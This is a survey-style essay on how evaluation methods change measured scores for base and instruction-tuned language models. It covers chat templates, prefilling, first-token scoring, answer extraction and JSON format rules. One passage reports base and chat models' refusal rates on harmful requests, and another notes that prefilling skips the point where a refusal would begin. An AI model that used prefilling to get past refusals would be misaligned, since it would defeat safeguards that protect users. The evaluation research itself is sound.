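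The same paper tested whether tuning only makes models more certain of the same answers. If so, a tuned model's top choice would match people's responses at least as often as before tuning. It matched them less often, so tuning must also have changed how the model ranks the options. This is evidence against the assumption that tuning lowers the probability of every ordinary answer by the same factor.

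The gap has also grown in newer models. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model tuned on earlier psychology experiments, became better at predicting responses in experiments it had not seen. The effect evidently depends more on what developers train a model to do than on further training itself.

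### Asking a model for its predictions

An evaluator who can't read a tuned model's probabilities might ask it which word comes next. Hu and Levy found that such answers often differ from the probabilities, but they didn't test chat models. Kuribayashi and colleagues asked tuned models to list the words of a sentence from least to most probable. The correlation between these lists and the models' actual surprisal was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

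Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran a larger follow-up, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, on 21 base and tuned models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. In the grammar experiment, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and then asked the model which was better. Both methods gave accurate results but agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Comparing probabilities was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while asking was more accurate for larger models.

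Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to its own predictions. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. They found no such advantage for grammar or word prediction. A model's answer about the next word may be correct, but it is poor evidence of the probability the model would have given that word in a story.

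Probabilities are not always the better measure. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". For nearly all models, reading probabilities gave lower accuracy than asking the model. In other cases, probabilities can't provide an answer at all. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of a passage about John and Bill that continues with "he". The probability of "he" is a single number, so it can't show which man the model takes the pronoun to mean.

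*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that asking a model questions tests something like comprehension, while measuring its probabilities tests something like production. If so, large models' success with questions is a real ability and not a flawed measurement of their predictions. Reporting a chat model's score on "name the next word" as a log-likelihood would still be a mistake.

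### Whether a base model is a clean control

Recent base models already behave somewhat like assistants, although all of these comparisons treat them as networks that have not yet been taught to do so. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models and to their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48 percent and the chat models 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests. The researchers counted replies that began with common refusal phrases as refusals, and they warn that small changes to a prompt can alter a base model's behaviour considerably.

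One explanation for base models' refusals is that chatbot text has spread across the web and into pretraining data. But LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, usually more bluntly than its chat version. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13 percent. A model may learn from ordinary text that assistants sometimes refuse, and a prompt written as a conversation may make a refusal more likely. The researchers didn't test passages from fiction, which may contain nothing that resembles a request.

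Developers also add instruction examples deliberately. Lawrence Chan pointed out in the same discussion that Qwen2's developers had included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in its pretraining, along with text written by earlier Qwen models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of the data for Gemma 2. These choices may have moved the base models' predictions towards an assistant's before official tuning began.

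Comparing a tuned model with its own base model therefore measures the effect of the developer's later tuning, but may miss the effect of instruction material in pretraining. Such material could partly explain the very small gap for Qwen2 in the psychology experiments, though the paper didn't test that explanation. Older base models saw less of it but predict less well. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so an evaluator can at least check how much instruction material the base model saw.

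## Does the chat template reveal the tuned model or distort it?

Sui's plain-text test ran tuned models outside their usual format. An evaluator could apply each model's chat template instead, but that changes which probability the evaluator measures, and this change alone can raise or lower the score.

### One passage in three forms

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a tuned model continues a templated conversation token by token, just as a base model continues a document. The special tokens that mark the turns differ between models, even when two developers start from the same base model, as with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral's template puts markers only around the user's messages, while Zephyr's labels both speakers.

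Take the story that breaks off at "She opened the kitchen drawer and took out the". Let c be this passage and s the marker that starts a text. Let u and a be the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns, and e the marker that ends a turn. Finally, let q be a request such as "Write a short story". An evaluator can then measure three different probabilities for "knife":

| Form | Probability measured | What usually comes next in text of this form |
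|---|---|---|
| Raw text | $P(\text{knife} \mid s, c)$ | The next word of the document |
| Passage in the user's turn | $P(\text{knife} \mid s, u, c, e, a)$ | The opening of a reply |
| Passage in the assistant's turn | $P(\text{knife} \mid s, u, q, e, a, c)$ | The next word of a reply already under way |

When the passage is in the user's turn, the chat template puts a marker after "the" that ends the message in mid-sentence, then another that opens the reply. In the conversations that developers use for tuning, replies begin with words such as "Sure", "I" or "Here". A sensible reply to half a sentence might begin with the bare word "knife", but it might also ask what the user wants, or start the sentence again with "She".

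Suppose that 5 percent of replies would begin by completing the sentence, and that "knife" keeps its old probability of 0.40 among those. Its probability as the first token of the reply is then 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02, and its loss rises from 0.916 to 3.912 nats, even though the model's predictions about how the story continues have not changed. If the evaluator adds "Reply with the next word only" and 95 percent of replies comply, the loss drops to 0.968 nats. In practice the instruction would probably also change which word the model ranks highest, since Hu and Levy found that prompted and direct tests often disagree.

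Prefilling avoids the opening by putting the passage in the assistant's turn. The evaluator writes the first words of the reply and removes the marker that would end the turn, so the next token has to continue the sentence. The resulting probability still isn't the raw-text probability, because the model now predicts the story as part of an assistant's reply, and the choice of q may also affect it.

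Small mistakes in applying the template can also change what is measured. If the evaluator leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. lm-evaluation-harness, the testing program maintained by the research group EleutherAI, therefore adds the marker by default. Prefilling needs more care with models that reason before answering. According to Hugging Face, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning section before the model writes anything, while prefilling the reasoning leaves it open.

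### Settings that change scores unnoticed

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness applies no chat template unless the evaluator asks for one. The code in its *Entry Points* prints a warning if the template is off and the model's settings contain "inst" or "chat", as the names of many tuned models do. A name such as gemma-3-27b-it contains neither, so it triggers no warning.

lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* advises evaluators whose tuned models do worse than expected to check that the template is on. That is sensible, but people who check only after a disappointing result will find the mistakes that lower scores and overlook the ones that raise them.

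lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains that the program normally puts a space between the prompt and the answer it scores, but omits it when a chat template is on, because the answer then directly follows the assistant marker. In many models' vocabularies, "knife" with a space in front of it and "knife" without one are different tokens with different probabilities, so comparing scores with and without the template may also mean comparing two different tokens.

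Adding no space before the answer works for a reply, which normally starts without one, but not for a sentence that continues from a prefilled opening. Evaluators can supply such an opening through the program's generation prefix setting. The example in the documentation, "The answer is: ", ends with a space. An evaluator who uses the kitchen-drawer passage as the prefix should check that a space comes before "knife", or the program might score "theknife".

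Researchers also differ on whether to score the token for an option letter with or without a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents a case for leaving out the space because the same token then appears in the list of options. The paper compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, in Llama 3.1. Without a space, the embedding of a correct letter has a similarity of 1.0 to the letter in the list, while a wrong letter has a similarity of about 0.3. With a space, the figures are about 0.6 and 0.2, so right and wrong options are harder to tell apart. The case for including the space is that ordinary text has one after "Answer:", so a model would normally write the token that includes it.

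Start tokens cause a similar problem. Many models expect one special token at the beginning of a text, and most templates already include it. If other software adds a second one, Hugging Face warns that performance can suffer. Red Hat's *Partner Model Validation Guide Oct 2025* (2025) mentions the overlap in its instructions for running EleutherAI's program, which has a separate setting for adding the token.

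Some templates also insert a default system prompt if the evaluator provides none. The template usually comes with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so a tokenizer update can change the template. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) states in one line that any defaults are those of a fixed tokenizer version. Without this statement, readers can't know which instructions the model received.

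The placement of worked examples can matter most. An evaluator can write them into the prompt above the real question, or present each one as an earlier exchange in which the user asks and the assistant answers. In EleutherAI's program, the main function for running tests uses separate exchanges by default, but the lower-level function it calls defaults to a single user turn. Two people who run the same test through different functions may therefore send different prompts.

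*Measured or Real?* (2026) compared writing two worked examples into the prompt with presenting them as chat turns, using 2,365 easy science questions. With the examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell to 36.6 percent under one of four instruction wordings. Presenting the same examples as chat turns raised it by more than 50 points. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B also lost accuracy with examples in the prompt and gained it with chat turns, while Falcon3-3B did about equally well either way.

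Most of these errors are easy to see in the text the model receives. EleutherAI's program can print the full prompts for the first few questions, and reading them takes a few minutes.

### Experiments with the template on and off

The strongest results against templates come from a side experiment in a study of skipping and repeating a model's layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without each model's template, and all six were less accurate with it. The prompt told the model to give only the final answer in a box, and included "What is 1+1?" as a worked example. For three of the models, the template version also added a system message.

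The team also tried other prompts on a larger set of questions. In one, they used the template, reworded the instruction, and presented the worked example as an earlier exchange. The table shows accuracy in percent for both comparisons.

| Model | Sample of 200: no template | Sample of 200: template, same prompt | Larger set: no template | Larger set: template, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
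| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

In the sample of 200, Qwen3-8B's loss amounts to one question and Qwen2.5-3B's to four, which could easily be chance. Four models lost much more, but two of the largest losses depended on the rest of the prompt. With the reworded prompt, Llama-3.2-3B did almost as well with the template as without it, and Qwen3-32B did much better with it. The reworded runs also used different grading software, so Qwen3-32B's gain can't be attributed to the template alone. Still, the template's effect isn't fixed, since one model scored 1 percent with the template in one prompt and 51.4 percent with it in another.

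A limit of 50 tokens per reply probably explains much of Qwen3-32B's collapse. Even without a template, the model often started to reason and ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. If the template made it reason more often, most of its replies would have been cut off before an answer. Westerhoff and colleagues used no template in their main experiments, which made sense for their purpose and token limit. Their result is only weak evidence that templates make models worse at mathematics.

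Scoring fixed answers avoids this problem, because there is no reply to cut short. Mosolova and Seddah scored their quiz questions this way, and an appendix gives results with templates for 27 of their 30 models. On the 3,300 questions in French, 15 of the 27 did better with the template, 11 did worse and one stayed the same. Average accuracy for the 27 was 0.52 with and without the template, so the average alone doesn't show that the template changed most models' scores.

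Chat templates greatly changed the accuracy of individual models. Olmo-3.1-32B rose from 0.39 to 0.50, and Qwen-3.5-27B fell from 0.50 to 0.35. Aya-32B had the highest accuracy without templates, at 0.69, but Llama-3.1-70B, which rose from 0.66 to 0.75, had the highest with them.

In the same study, the smaller Qwen model's score also fell, from 0.43 to 0.32. This is possibly because Qwen's recent models can reason before they answer, so they may not usually begin a reply with the answer. Mosolova and Seddah didn't test this explanation. They also ran EleutherAI's program with its default settings, which presumably removed the space before each answer whenever the template was on. Their figures would then combine the effects of adding the template and removing the space.

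Chat templates help most clearly when the test consists of user requests. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) describes a test of seven chat models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words. All seven followed instructions better with their templates, and Zephyr-7b-beta gained the most, a reported 39 percent. The models are old, but the result makes sense because developers tune chat models on requests in this format. The article's author did not expect the same gains on every kind of test.

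*The Price of Format* (2025) found that tuned models produced text with less variety in meaning and topic when prompted through structured chat templates than through simpler instructions. A template could therefore distort a test on fiction, because a model that concentrates on a few likely continuations may give less probability to the author's more unusual one. But the paper used automated metrics to measure the variety of generated text, not the models' loss on human writing. The mathematics, quiz and instruction tests don't measure that loss either, so they can't show how much a template would have changed Sui's results.

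### A leaderboard that made templates the default

Hugging Face launched the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, in June 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, it worked with EleutherAI to update the testing program and added support for chat templates, which users had often requested. Hugging Face's *FAQ* explains that the submission form switched the template on automatically for chat models. The submitter, who was not always the model's developer, could switch it off.

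pankajmathur, who developed orca_mini_v6_8b, soon objected in *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues* that someone else had submitted the model with the template on. It scored 1.38 out of 100 on the leaderboard's MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Without the template, pankajmathur measured an accuracy of 35.64 percent. The leaderboard rescaled its scores so that random guessing counted as zero. On that scale, 35.64 percent would be about 28.5, still far above 1.38.

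The same model scored 1.11 on IFEval with the template, but about 33 and 46 percent on pankajmathur's two measures without it. The seven chat models in the earlier IFEval test showed the opposite pattern. A likely explanation is a fault in this model's template or in how the software applied it. A leaderboard maintainer pointed out that pankajmathur had not presented worked examples as separate turns, but this can't explain the IFEval result because that test used no examples.

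When Etherll reported in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation* that another model's scores had dropped sharply with the template on, a maintainer answered that the leaderboard should use the template because the model came with one. That rule is reasonable for measuring how a model performs in conversation. But the maintainer also acknowledged that the leaderboard showed only a model's latest run, whichever format it had used.

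Other problems came from the software. In *Add fewshot_as_multiturn column*, a maintainer told djstrong that the team had rerun Google's Gemma models after a fix to how the testing program handled tokens.

The policy also complicated comparisons between tuned models and their base models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 and its base model 19.67. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive tuning had damaged the model's knowledge. It may have, but under the default policy the tuned model would have run with a template and the base model without one, so part of the gap could come from the format. Evaluators would have to test both models in both formats to separate the two effects.

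In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had closed. Hugging Face lists it as archived and says that more than 11,000 models were evaluated across its two versions.

### Choosing a form

Raw text is best for measuring how well a network predicts human writing. An evaluator can score every word of a story without waiting for a reply to begin. For a tuned model, the result shows how well it predicts plain documents, not the best it can do in any format.

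To test how a tuned model responds to users, an evaluator should put the passage in the user's turn with a clear request and read the reply. This tests the model together with its own template and the system prompt that users will have. Chat services often allow only this kind of test, and the company applies the template out of sight. The probability of the reply's first word is a poor measure of story prediction here because it depends heavily on how the model usually begins its replies.

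Prefilling helps evaluators find out why a tuned model fails. If "knife" is unlikely as the first word of a reply but likely after a prefilled passage, the model predicts the story reasonably well but would have opened its reply with something else. Prefilling requires control over the text after the assistant marker, which evaluators always have with downloaded weights. It is the wrong way to measure refusals, because it skips the point where a refusal would normally begin.

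Prefilling the opening of the answer also stops a model from reasoning first, which some evaluators want. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested 29 downloadable models of up to 35 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and language questions. In one condition, the researchers asked for the final answer without any working, and in another they prefilled the opening of the answer and, in most tests, allowed only 16 more tokens. The second condition was necessary because some models reason even when told not to, and this changed which models appeared to gain most from reasoning. In a last-word test, prefilling likewise separates a model's immediate prediction from one it reaches by reasoning.

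## Do answer-format rules change what a model can do, or only what gets counted?

Evaluators who can't prefill a reply usually ask for the answer in a fixed form, such as a single letter, a single word or JSON (a text format with named fields). If the reply earns no credit, the model may have been able to answer but worded it differently ("a kitchen blade" for "knife"), or the evaluator's code may have missed an answer that any reader would find. Alternatively, the format rule may have made the model answer worse, for instance by leaving it no room to reason.

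Evaluators who kept the replies can fix counting errors afterwards, but they can't recover an answer that the format rule kept the model from reaching. In a test of single missing words, counting errors are probably the larger problem, while on hard mathematics some format rules prevent models from reaching many right answers.

### Letters the model would not have written

First-token scoring needs no extraction and always produces a letter, because the evaluator ignores every token except the option letters. Suppose a model is about to decline a survey question. It gives a probability of 0.97 to "I", the start of "I can't share opinions", and 0.002 to A, 0.001 to B, 0.006 to C and 0.001 to D. The evaluator records C. If the evaluator rescales the four letter probabilities to add up to 1, C gets 60 percent, which looks like a fairly firm opinion, although the model would begin a reply with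 C only about once in 170 attempts.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues measured how often the option whose letter had the highest first-token probability differed from the option the model chose in its written reply. They gave 414 survey questions on public issues to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order each time. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in each reply. "Refused" was one of the options, and replies that declined to answer in other words also counted as "Refused".

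First-token scoring did not match the written response on 66.2 percent of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explain much of the difference, since the small model declined 51.4 percent of the questions and the large one fewer than 10 percent. But many mismatches did not involve refusals. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced mismatches for five of the six, while showing them a sample answer often increased mismatches. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring chose C for Llama2-70b-Chat about 85 percent of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

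On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0 percent on its written answers and 34.9 percent on first tokens. A Mistral model with few mismatches between first token and written answer scored 53.6 and 53.2 percent. First-token scoring thus underestimated the models least likely to begin their answers with an option letter.

The follow-up, *Look at the Text*, linked mismatches to how steady the answers were. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of each model's choices, which is zero if the model always picks the same option and rises as its choices vary. For Llama2-7b-Chat, which had a mismatch rate of 51.4 percent, entropy was 1.04 for first tokens and 0.68 for written answers. For the Mistral model, which had a rate of 10.2 percent, it was 0.52 for both. Written answers were steadier even than first-token answers corrected for a preference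 for particular letters, but only for the two models with mismatch rates above 50 percent.

Part of the problem was that the researchers measured probabilities at the first token, before some models had begun to answer. Llama 2 models always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead made the probability-based answers slightly steadier, though still less steady than the written ones.

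### What still holds for newer models

These mismatch rates come from models of 2023 and early 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, which usually give a single letter when asked, as most models in the 2026 translation study did. Scoring by probability can also give less variable results than scoring written answers. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B the same exam questions under different personas, such as a woman, a refugee or an AI. Accuracy varied less across personas when they scored each option by log-likelihood (an average standard deviation of 0.013) than when the model wrote its answer (0.020). Their prompt asked for only a letter, so the model was unlikely to begin with anything else.

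The first token of a reply often reflects how a model usually begins more than what it will answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced the model to begin with less likely tokens, it solved nearly as many problems.

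First-token scoring can misread a response even when it starts with an option letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example "A possible answer could be C", which would be scored as A. They tested eight models with and without a prefilled phrase that leads into the answer. Prefilling raised Gemma-2-9B's first-token accuracy on MMLU from 33.9 to 72.1 percent, a gain that doesn't reflect new knowledge. Using an instruction in the prompt instead raised it to 70.2 percent. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, however, the instruction lowered accuracy from 65.1 to 58.1 percent, while prefilling raised it to 66.0.

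Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a more extreme failure in Qwen3 models. They quoted a reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as an answer. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The scoring code still computed a forecast from the tiny probabilities of the five numbers at that position.

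Guo and colleagues propose a check that needs no right answers. The evaluator adds up the probability of every token that could begin an allowed answer:

$$\mu(c)=\sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid c)$$

Here c is the whole prompt, and T is the set of distinct first tokens of the allowed answers. For the survey question above, μ is 0.01. For Qwen3-4B's forecasts, the median μ was about 10⁻¹⁵. Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. When they prefilled the answer with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median rose above 0.5 on all nine models they tested. The prefilled words also improved how well the forecasts ranked right answers above wrong ones, raising the average AUC over three Qwen3 models from 0.49 to 0.62 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

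A low sum is a warning sign, but the options' relative probabilities can still be informative. In another test from the same paper, the model gave "True" and "False" almost no combined probability, yet comparing the two still predicted quite well whether its own answers to trivia questions were right (AUC 0.86).

It isn't enough for the allowed answers to rank high, because a high-ranking token can still be very unlikely. *MORABLES* (2025), a multiple-choice test about the morals of fables, notes that GPT-4o's option letters were consistently among the 20 most likely tokens. OpenAI's service gave probabilities only for those 20. But in one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a token that could begin an allowed answer ranked fifth and had a probability of about five in a trillion.

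### How much extraction misses

Reading the whole reply avoids these problems but requires a rule for finding the answer in it. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), Molfese, Moroni and colleagues had four people read 1,000 replies from eight tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and identify the answer option in each. They compared these readings with three automatic methods: first-token probabilities, pattern matching (searching for phrases such as "The answer is"), and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers.

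The table shows results on a corrected version of MMLU. Agreement with human readers is Cohen's kappa times 100. The agreement figure for xFinder is for the larger of two versions.

| Prompt | Accuracy by pattern matching | Replies with no match | Accuracy by xFinder | Agreement with people: patterns / xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format rule | 57.8% | 5.5% | 59.7% | 90.7 / 95.8 |
| Reason first | 57.6% | 8.2% | 60.3% | 84.3 / 89.7 |
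| Fixed answer format | 57.7% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 97.9 / 98.4 |
| Five solved examples | 60.3% | 0.8% | 60.7% | 97.3 / 97.3 |

Requiring a fixed format made the models' answers slightly worse, but pattern matching hid the loss because it missed so many of the longer replies. By xFinder's count, the models scored 2.3 points higher with reasoning than with the fixed format. By pattern matching, they scored 57.6 percent with reasoning and 57.7 percent with the fixed format. xFinder shows a gain from reasoning of 3.6 points in science and mathematics subjects and none in the humanities, presumably because humanities questions mostly test recall.

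First-token probabilities agreed least with the human readers, at 74.7 without a format rule and 94.1 with one.

Using a language model to extract answers introduces its own errors. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another. Human readers had marked such replies as having no valid answer, but xFinder's larger version did so for only 1.9 percent of them. This is partly a matter of convention, since many evaluators would accept the last line. A more serious fault is that when the replies didn't settle on any option, xFinder still picked one in 15 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the wording. About 70 percent of those picks were the correct answer, so it had evidently solved the question itself and reported its own answer as the other model's.

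### The dispute over JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that required formats make the answers themselves worse. They compared free text with three ways of getting JSON or similar formats: asking for the format in the prompt, switching on a "JSON mode" meant to guarantee valid JSON, and letting the model answer freely, then converting its answer in a second step. On reasoning tasks, such as joining the last letters of four names, the formats usually lowered accuracy, and JSON mode did worst in most cases. The two-step method was about as accurate as free text. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as the other methods or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

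Tam and colleagues argued that extraction errors were not the main cause of lower scores under format rules. On the last-letter task, only 0.15 percent of Llama 3 8B's JSON replies were unreadable, but its score was 38 points lower than with free text. Extraction errors probably did matter in other cases. When the prompt specified the JSON fields, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87 to 23 percent, and about 60 percent of its JSON replies were unreadable.

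The paper's own results also give reason to doubt that strictness causes the harm. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field on the last-letter task, so it answered without reasoning first. GPT-4o mini scored 76 percent on the same task in JSON mode, 83 percent in free text, and 86 percent with a stricter method that enforces an exact list of fields.

Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, came from .txt, a company that works on software for enforcing output formats and so has an interest in the result. Kurt points out that the free-text and JSON prompts were not equivalent. One JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not identify a tool or mention JSON or the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that explained the format and gave an example, then ran Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task with and without enforcement. The model scored 77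 percent with enforcement and 73 percent without. On 150 questions, that is a difference of about six answers, which is too few to show that enforcement helps, but the sharp drop that Tam and colleagues had reported did not recur.

Kurt also rescored free-text replies that Tam and colleagues had published. The replies scored 35 percent when a strict pattern extracted the answers, 57 percent with the language model used in the original study, and 61 percent with a handwritten set of looser patterns. The strict pattern had rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R." Changing the extraction rule moved the score by up to 26 points, far more than enforcement did.

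*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the best test of the dispute. It gave models the same prompt requesting a format, with and without enforcement. Any difference between those two runs came from enforcement, and any difference between the unenforced run and free text came from the request. The six downloadable models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, science and logic in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss or gain, 36 already showed it without enforcement.

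Lee and colleagues tried to exclude scoring errors from these figures. Code that extracted the mathematics answers missed correct ones in some formats, which made the loss look larger, so they had a language model judge whether each answer was equivalent to the right one. Enforcing the required format raised the share of replies that followed it from 56 to 92 percent but didn't raise accuracy, which also suggests that most of the remaining loss was real.

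Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the loss. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when they were only asked to use a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, a format similar to JSON, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of working out the problem.

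*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict the result for Claude Haiku 4.5. On hard mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 88.7 percent with ordinary reasoning to 52.5 percent in JSON. But Fan's prompt was much more demanding, running to 1,774 characters and requiring separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A prompt asking for the same content in prose gave 80.7 percent, so about 8 points of the loss came from the longer instructions and 28 from writing the answer as JSON. Much of the loss came from replies cut off at the length limit, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish.

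In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well in JSON and prose, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on competition problems, a difference of seven questions out of 133. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning when a problem is near the limit of what the model can solve. This explanation fits most of these results, though "spare capacity" is hard to measure separately from the losses it is supposed to explain. Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy before the JSON prompt, but only Haiku's accuracy dropped sharply.

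Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show mathematically why enforcement alone need not hurt. At each step, the software removes the tokens that would break the format and scales up the rest. If P(y) is the probability of the right answer y without enforcement, its probability with enforcement is

$$P_C(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Z}$$

where Z multiplies together, for each step on the way to y, the share of probability on allowed tokens. Z can't exceed 1, so enforcement can't make the right answer less likely. This holds only if the format allows the right answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. When the format also covers the reasoning, as in most of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, the model may reason differently and the guarantee no longer applies.

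In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, format enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt stayed the same. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4 percent, came from rules that also narrowed the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters on the last-letter task. Such rules are useful in a product, but in an evaluation they give the model a hint. Like Lee and colleagues and Kurt, Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the difference between free text and JSON to what the prompt asks for, not to enforcement.

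### A one-word reply

A last-word test requires one word rather than a JSON object full of reasoning, so its format rule should harm the answer less, though none of these studies tested that directly. Evaluators can still easily miscount the replies. Suppose an evaluator gives a tuned model the kitchen-drawer story, where the author's next word is "knife", and asks for that word only. The table shows how three scoring rules treat various replies. Lenient matching here ignores capitals, quotation marks and punctuation, then takes the last word of the reply. Probability scoring uses the probability that the reply's first token is "knife", and the table assumes that the reply shown is by far the most likely one.

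| Reply | Exact match | Lenient match | Probability of "knife" as first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| knife | Right | Right | High |
| Knife. | Wrong | Right | Low, because "Knife" is a different token |
| "knife" (in quotation marks) | Wrong | Right | Low, because a quotation mark comes first |
| She opened the kitchen drawer and took out the knife. | Wrong | Right | Low, because "She" comes first |
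| The next word is knife, I think. | Wrong | Wrong, because it takes "think" | Low, because "The" comes first |
| blade | Wrong | Wrong | Low |

The first five replies contain the same prediction. "Blade" is a different word with a similar meaning, and no clean-up rule will count it as correct. That is reasonable in a test like LAMBADA, which requires the author's exact word.

Differences in how models format their answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers "knife" 70 percent of the time and "spoon" 30 percent. Whichever word it chooses, 40 percent of its replies are the bare word, 25 percent put the word in quotation marks, 25 percent repeat the whole sentence, and 10 percent add a comment such as "I think". Model B answers "knife" only 50 percent of the time but always replies with a bare word.

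| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 28% | 50% |
| Lenient match | 63% | 50% |
| A person reads the reply | 70% | 50% |
| Loss on "knife" as first token | 1.27 nats | 0.69 nats |
| "Knife" as a share of bare "knife" and "spoon" | 70% | 50% |

Exact matching and the loss both rank model B above model A, although model A predicts the author's word more often. Comparing only the two candidate words ranks the models correctly here, but this assumes that model A's choice of word doesn't affect how it phrases the reply.

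Real models differ at least this much in how often they give a bare answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computed the probability that a model asked to choose a number would reply with a valid number and nothing else. In the tuned-model conditions kept for the main analysis, this probability ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1. In other conditions it fell to 0.002 and, for Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefilled opening, below 0.0001.

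Enforcing a one-word reply solves only part of the problem. If the software allows only letters, it blocks the opening quotation mark, which raises model A's probability of "knife" from 0.28 to 0.28/0.75, or about 0.37. But "She" and "The" are also words, so when the model would have repeated the sentence, it now writes "She" and has to stop. The result satisfies Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee, since "knife" has become more likely, but a third of the replies are now "She". Limiting the output to a list of plausible next words would avoid this, but it would turn the test into multiple choice and force an answer from a model that would have declined.

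Very loose matching causes the opposite error. If the evaluator accepts any reply that contains the right word, "It isn't a knife, it's a spoon" counts as correct when the answer is "knife". The LAMBADA passage about the chains is more prone to this error because the missing word also appears earlier in the story. A model that repeats the passage and ends it with "gun" would still get credit for "chains". The evaluator can avoid this by removing the repeated passage before searching the reply.

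A language model can extract any answers from the remaining comments and half-sentences, as xFinder does for exam questions, but evaluators should give it only the reply. If they also give it the story, it may supply the missing word itself.

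## How often do filters block ordinary literary text?

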